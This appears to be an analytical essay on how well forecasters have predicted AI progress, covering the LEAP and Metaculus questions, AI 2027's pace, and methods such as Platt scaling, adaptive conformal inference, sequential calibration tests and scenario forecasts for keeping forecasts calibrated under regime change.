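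A forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems can depend as much on the question's wording as on the mathematics. LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says it is, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. Mayland noticed that this nearly ruled out 2027 and answered 2%. For 2030 he answered 40%, about twice the panel's median of 20%.

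A solution from September 2026 cannot satisfy the two-year rule before September 2028, so Mayland's 2% will almost certainly score well, even though AI solved a problem more than a year before the deadline. If Todd's 7% was an answer to the same question, it will also count as a success in the panel's records, although he calls it "woefully off". A good Brier score on this question is evidence that a forecaster read the rules, but only weak evidence that they understood AI.

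Forecasts on other versions of the question were very different. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem to be solved, whenever that happens (isinlor 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*). A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires the AI to work on its own and a journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, the median answer of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alexander doesn't give the wording behind the 5% forecast, so it is hard to tell exactly how badly it failed.

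### One surprise in twenty

Alexander also reports that some experts don't think forecasting AI is a special problem, and there is a decent case for their view. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and people remember the surprises. The superforecasters matched the experts over the whole 2022 tournament. The Metaculus forecasts showed no overall bias. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

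How much one miss should change our view of forecasters depends on how the miss was selected. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that forecasters misjudge AI so badly that events they put at 5% happen 40% of the time. If somebody picked one such question in advance and the event happened, the chance that the forecasters are this badly miscalibrated would rise from 20% to 67%. But if a critic went through twenty independent 5% questions and reported only that at least one of the events had happened, it would rise only to 28%, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 64% chance of at least one such miss. The results of all twenty questions would be far more informative, because a calibrated forecaster should have about one miss and the miscalibrated one about eight.

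Todd's list is better evidence than a single anecdote because it includes forecasts that held up. His own guess of six-hour tasks by the end of 2026 seems about right, and his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may prove too high. But the list is one panellist's selection, and the misses on it are related. New models improved both mathematics and programming scores, and better products raised revenue. Correlated questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so his misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro might reflect little more than a single mistaken expectation that the faster trend would fade.

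Selection can't explain the 2022 tournament's results so easily, because its organisers wrote the questions beforehand and reported all 38 that resolved. The 2022 and 2025 forecasts also cover different years and models, but they don't provide many independent trials. If errors in each of three periods were equally likely to go in either direction, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The size of the errors makes luck less plausible, and the only reason I don't rule it out is that nobody has published a complete scored list for 2025 and 2026.

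### Forecasts that were too fast

Some well-known forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, described AI that automates its own research by 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

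The gap looks much larger in data on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of how long a task AI can complete with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, extrapolations from benchmark results gave task lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*'s forecasts were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. Tasks inside a company are messier than benchmark tasks, so a forecaster can predict benchmark results accurately and still be badly wrong about real work. Prieto noticed the same split in 2023, when scores rose faster than expected but the other measures lagged. Revenue is the main exception, since forecasters underestimated it too.

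Skill at forecasting AI doesn't automatically transfer to other subjects either. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) judges that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) held up, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones didn't. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and the scale of the largest training run in 2024. Nardo argues that people earned their reputations for forecasting AI when its course depended mainly on technical trends, and that politics and economics now matter more. Extrapolating trends worked well for technical forecasts but often works badly for political and economic ones.

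### Which errors would show miscalibration?

Percentiles like Prieto's can help separate bad luck from a faulty method. Suppose that on 20 new benchmark questions, the outcomes fall on average at the 65th percentile of the forecasts. If the questions are independent, that is 2.3 standard errors above the expected 50th, which would be good evidence that the forecasts are too low. If the correlation between any two outcomes is 0.2, the gap is only about one standard error, which often happens by chance. Outcomes clustered at both ends of the range would show that the forecasts are too narrow.

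Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus asked Prieto whether forecasters would keep underestimating benchmarks, judged only on questions that hadn't yet resolved. This is the right test, because a bias found by sorting old questions into categories may be an accident of the sorting. Prieto was 80% confident that forecasters had underestimated benchmarks until then, but he expected them to have learned from it. Metaculus then opened a question on whether the bias would persist.

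If a shared shock caused forecasters' misses, the misses should stop once forecasters know about the shock. In 2022 hardly anyone had foreseen what large language models would do, so one big surprise could explain every miss in the tournament. That explanation is weaker for August 2025, when the panel's forecast was still too low after three years of rapid progress. Todd says his own forecasts improved after he corrected his method at the end of 2025. The 5% forecast from summer 2025 suggests that other forecasters had not corrected theirs, though it is only one forecast and its wording is uncertain.

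Revisions also offer evidence about forecasters' calibration before outcomes are known. A calibrated forecaster's revisions should average out to zero, because any change the forecaster could predict should already be in the forecast. Rises and falls needn't be equally common, since a 5% forecast usually drifts down a little and occasionally jumps up a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, both groups gave more weight than they had nine months earlier to AI becoming one of the most important technologies in history. Several large upward revisions in a row would suggest that forecasters were reacting too slowly to news they already had, but a single one doesn't show this.

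The 2022 tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct answer nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given the correct answer 99% and the experts 91%, which is hardly any evidence about whom to trust.

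## How can forecasts be kept calibrated when conditions change?

Todd's forecasts of AI progress improved after he changed his method in response to a run of misses. Statistical methods can make such corrections automatically, but they can use only events whose outcomes are known. A forecaster can also prepare for a change in advance by estimating how likely it is and what would follow. Either approach can be combined with the averaging and simple benchmarks that helped economists after structural breaks.

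### Giving recent results more weight

Platt scaling, in the general form that Murphy used, has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

log-odds of corrected forecast = a × (log-odds of original forecast) + b

The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Raising the multiplier *a* pushes forecasts away from 50%, and raising the constant *b* makes them all higher. The √3 adjustment sets *a* to 1.73 and *b* to zero, so it can correct hedging but can't adjust for a change in the base rate. If events of some kind become more common and a 10% forecast should now be 25%, the right values are *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.1, which triples the odds.

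A forecaster has to estimate a and b from resolved questions. To keep up with changing conditions, it can refit them as outcomes arrive and give older outcomes less weight. The table covers a simplified case in which the forecaster only estimates how often one kind of event happens, and each new outcome multiplies the weight of every earlier one by 0.95 or 0.99. It shows the average results when the true rate jumps from 10% to 25%.

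| Weighting | Typical random error before the jump | Estimate 20 outcomes after the jump | Estimate 100 outcomes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 0.95 | 4.8 points | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Multiply by 0.99 | 2.1 points | 12.7% | 19.5% |
| Equal weight, 2,000 earlier outcomes | 0.7 points | 10.1% | 10.7% |

The fastest method follows the jump well but is noisy the rest of the time. In a stable period, its noise adds about 0.0019 to the Brier score of every forecast, compared with the 0.99 weighting. After the jump, it lowers the total Brier score by about 0.9. It is therefore worth using only if jumps this large happen more often than about once every 500 outcomes, or once every five years for a forecaster who answers 100 such questions a year.

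Developers can make a new correction less noisy by mixing it with an old one. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) fits one correction to all the questions resolved so far and another to those from the current regime. The second correction gets a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of questions resolved in that regime, so its weight is 17% after ten questions and 80% after 200. The study used this method on probabilities that didn't come from a language model. Someone still has to decide which questions belong to the new regime.

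The variety of recent results can matter more than their number. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested ways to correct predictions of whether people will click on ads. Corrections fitted to six hours of data, typically 740,000 ad views, often made the predictions worse, while those fitted to 12 hours seldom did. But 93,000 views spread over the 12 hours worked nearly as well as all 1.86 million. For an AI forecaster, 500 questions about a single crisis are like the six-hour sample, because they reflect only one set of conditions.

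### Learned corrections and training on resolved questions

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Dai, Teehan and colleagues, who also built Daily Oracle, tested a more elaborate correction for language models' forecasts. They trained a small language model to read a question and another model's forecast and produce a corrected probability. The small model learned from outcomes and human crowd forecasts on Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved before April 2025. The researchers fitted simpler corrections to questions from April to July 2025, then tested all the corrections on questions that resolved from August 2025 to January 2026.

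They also tested the corrections on 3,208 questions that resolved after August 2025 on Kalshi, another prediction market. Each cell in the table gives the Brier score, then the expected calibration error, for the model Qwen3-32B. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.158, 0.111 | 0.238, 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142, 0.079 | 0.251, 0.148 |
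| Isotonic regression | 0.137, 0.040 | 0.244, 0.141 |
| Learned correction | 0.133, 0.046 | 0.228, 0.059 |
| Version of the model trained on resolved questions | 0.137, 0.046 | 0.258, 0.159 |

Every correction still helped months later on the original platforms, but only the learned one helped on Kalshi. Both tests covered similar dates, so the other corrections probably failed on Kalshi because its questions were different rather than because time had passed. The learned correction may have done better because it can take a question's subject into account, while Platt scaling adjusts every 80% forecast the same way. But the researchers didn't choose the test period to include a major change in conditions, so the results don't show that the learned correction would keep working through one.

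The last row shows a model that another group trained on 5,120 questions generated from news up to January 2025. Such training rewards a model for forecasts that turn out well, and it can improve discrimination as well as calibration. On Kalshi, though, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. A smaller model, OpenForecaster-8B, improved on its untrained version both on the original platforms (Brier score 0.157 against 0.185) and on Kalshi (0.244 against 0.258). However, Platt scaling the untrained version gave a better score on the original platforms, 0.151, with far less computation.

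In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster-8B on about 52,000 questions that language models wrote from news articles published up to April 2025, because they considered waiting for new events too slow. The model gave an answer and a probability for each question, and the training rewarded correct answers and accurate probabilities. Rewarding only correct answers worsened calibration, while rewarding only accurate probabilities made the model explore less on hard questions. The gains held on questions from May to August 2025, and Dai and colleagues' later test suggests they lasted until January 2026. But all the training questions came from 2024 and early 2025, so the model learned how often things happened in that period.

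Training on resolved questions doesn't guarantee good calibration even in the short run. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found that another model trained this way was still overconfident. Small classifiers that read the model's internal activations gave much better calibrated probabilities. But they require access to those activations, and they too learn from resolved questions, so they could also become less reliable when conditions change.

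### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set the range around a numerical forecast. For example, if 90% of a forecaster's past errors were two points or smaller, the 90% range is the forecast plus or minus two points. This works as long as future errors resemble past ones.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the range after every outcome:

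new working rate = old working rate + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. The working rate is the share of past errors that the next range may leave out. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.02, one miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 8.2%, so the next range must cover 91.8% of past errors. Each outcome inside the range raises the rate by 0.2 points, so nine of them offset one miss. Five misses in a row lower the rate from 10% to 1%, and a sixth takes it below zero, which makes the range infinitely wide.

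A forecast range wide enough to cover 99% of past errors can be far too narrow if those errors come from a calm period. For US inflation, a 99% range built from errors between 1984 and 2004 would have captured only about 60% of outcomes if errors had returned to their 1970s size. Such ranges work better when the forecaster replaces older errors in the sample with recent ones.

A larger step reacts faster but makes the ranges swing between too wide and too narrow. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005, so a single miss lowered the working miss rate only from 10% to 9.55%. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, measured how much adapting worsens forecasts when nothing changes. On simulated independent errors, raising the step from 0.001 to 0.128 led to a roughly 7% worse score on a measure that penalises both wide ranges and misses.

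Gibbs and Candès proved that the average miss rate approaches the target no matter how the outcomes are generated. With a 10% target and a step of 0.02, the average miss rate after T forecasts is within 46/T of the target, or within five percentage points after 920 forecasts. The guarantee covers only the average over all forecasts, so it allows many misses just after a change. A method that gave an infinitely wide range for nine of every ten forecasts and an empty range for the tenth would also satisfy it.

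The method did well in two tests on real data. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks' prices and showed results for four on which fixed ranges had clearly failed. The adaptive ranges stayed close to 90% coverage, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. Gibbs and Candès also replayed county results from the 2020 US presidential election in order of time zone. Fixed ranges missed too often when the count reached a new time zone, but adaptive ones did not. In both tests, each outcome was known before the next forecast.

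Language models' ranges need such a correction even without a regime change. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models' 90% ranges for 1,000 quantities in the news. The best model's ranges contained 79.1% of the outcomes and the worst model's 61.5%. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. A single working rate for all questions would therefore tend to make ranges too wide for small quantities and leave them too narrow for large ones. The method is also of little use for yes/no questions, where it outputs "yes", "no" or "either" instead of a probability.

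### Watching for a change

A forecaster can keep its usual method and watch for signs that the method has stopped working. Suppose the forecaster gave 20 events a 10% chance each, and six of them happened. If the forecasts were right and the events independent, the chance of six or more happening would be about 1.1%. If the correlation between any two events were 0.2, that chance would be about 12% under a standard model of correlated events.

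Checking calibration repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. A tester who runs an ordinary test at the 5% level on 20 separate batches of forecasts has a 64% chance of at least one. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) proposed tests that remain valid however often the tester checks the results.

Their tests work like a gambler's bets against the forecaster. Suppose the gambler starts with $1 and suspects that events given a 10% chance really happen 25% of the time. Each event that happens multiplies the stake by 0.25/0.10, or 2.5, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83. If the forecasts are right, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $100 is at most 1%. Statisticians call the stake an e-value.

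After six events in 20, the stake is $19, well short of $100. If the true rate is 25%, the stake takes a little over 50 outcomes on average to reach $100. If the gambler had already bet through 50 outcomes before the change, the stake would typically have shrunk to about three cents, delaying the alarm by about 40 outcomes. Correlated questions delay it further. If all 20 events depended on one election, multiplying the bets would overstate the evidence. Averaging them is always valid, but it gives a stake of only $1.33.

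*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applies these tests to monthly inflation forecasts from several statistical models. For a group of models that forecast many economic series together, the stake against the US forecasts grew to between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁶ during the 2008–2009 crisis. A standard test on the whole sample detected no problem with the same models' one-month forecasts. In the euro area, the stake against one model's three-month forecasts passed the alarm level by mid-2021, more than a year before inflation peaked.

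The stake can also fall while forecasts are badly calibrated. One US model's ranges were too wide in the 1990s, so the test began betting that they would be too wide. Those bets lost when the ranges became too narrow in the early 2000s. An alarm also doesn't show what the new probabilities should be.

### Why long-horizon forecasts get little help

All these methods learn from errors, and the error of a five-year forecast is not known for five years. El Halabi and Brandt worked out how such delays affect adaptive conformal inference. If outcomes arrive after 52 forecasts instead of one, the limit on the gap between the miss rate and the target becomes 52 times larger. For weekly forecasts one year ahead, with the same target and step as before, it would take 920 years for the guaranteed limit to fall to five percentage points. That is a worst case, but in their simulations the benefit of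 adapting also largely disappeared once the delay exceeded the time over which errors stayed related to one another.

Forecasts made before a change start to miss soon after it, so a monitor can raise an alarm without waiting a full forecast horizon. But those forecasts didn't take the change into account. Forecasters who know about the change may already have adjusted their new forecasts, and correcting for the old errors would then adjust them twice. For example, if the Federal Reserve had added its three-percentage-point miss for 2022 to its forecast for 2023, it would have predicted inflation at about twice the actual rate.

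*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) identifies a related problem, in which a method overshoots because it issues several more forecasts before it can see the effect of its last adjustment. Monitoring also loses power. For forecasts 12 months ahead, Grob and colleagues need the average stake to reach about $675 instead of $100 for the same protection against false alarms.

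A correction fitted to today's AI forecasters on ten-year questions would not be ready until 2036, and by then nobody would have used those models for years.

### Forecasting over scenarios

A forecaster can allow for a change before seeing any errors by splitting the forecast into scenarios. Suppose an event has a 5% chance if conditions hold and a 40% chance if they change, and the chance of a change is 10%. The forecast is

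0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%

Forecasters can estimate the chance of a change from history, a prediction market, expert judgement or a model of regimes. El Halabi and Brandt give a formula for two regimes that alternate at random. If each has a 90% chance of continuing for another year, the chance of being in the other regime is 10% after one year, 34% after five and 45% after ten. If the event has the same 5% chance under the current regime and 40% under the other, its forecast probability rises from 8.5% to 17% and then 21%. The scenario method is therefore most useful at long horizons, where forecasters gain the least from learning from errors.

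The chance that conditions will change is the least certain input. A forecaster may have seen hundreds of events under current conditions, and can sometimes use other countries or periods to estimate the 40% chance of the event after a change, but has usually seen only a few changes. If conditions changed in three of the last 30 years, the true yearly chance of a change could plausibly be from 2% to 27%, which puts the forecast between 5.7% and 14.3%. Replacing the 40% with anything from 20% to 60% moves the forecast only between 6.5% and 10.5%. The historical record is also less reliable if people disagree about what counts as a change.

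Language models may not estimate the chance of such a change well, since they greatly overestimated the probability of rare events in Lee and colleagues' simulated city. General warnings that a trend might end also didn't reliably fix their forecasts, so scenarios probably need to be specific.

Monitoring can improve the estimate. In the example of six events in 20, the $19 stake is also a likelihood ratio, so the results are 19 times as likely if the rate has risen to 25% as if it is still 10%. A forecaster who had put the chance of that rise at 10% should now put it at 68% and raise the forecast for the next event from 11.5% to about 20%. This assumes the events are independent and any change came before the first of them.

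If an event has a 5% chance under current conditions and a 40% chance after a change, and the change itself has a 10% chance, the accurate forecast is 8.5%. That forecast will look miscalibrated whether or not the change happens, and a single year's questions may all depend on the same change. It also improves the expected Brier score by only about 0.001 over a forecast of 5%. Forecasters can give users more information by publishing the 5%, the 40% and the chance of a change separately. A user who learns that conditions have changed can then switch to 40% at once, without waiting for errors to accumulate.
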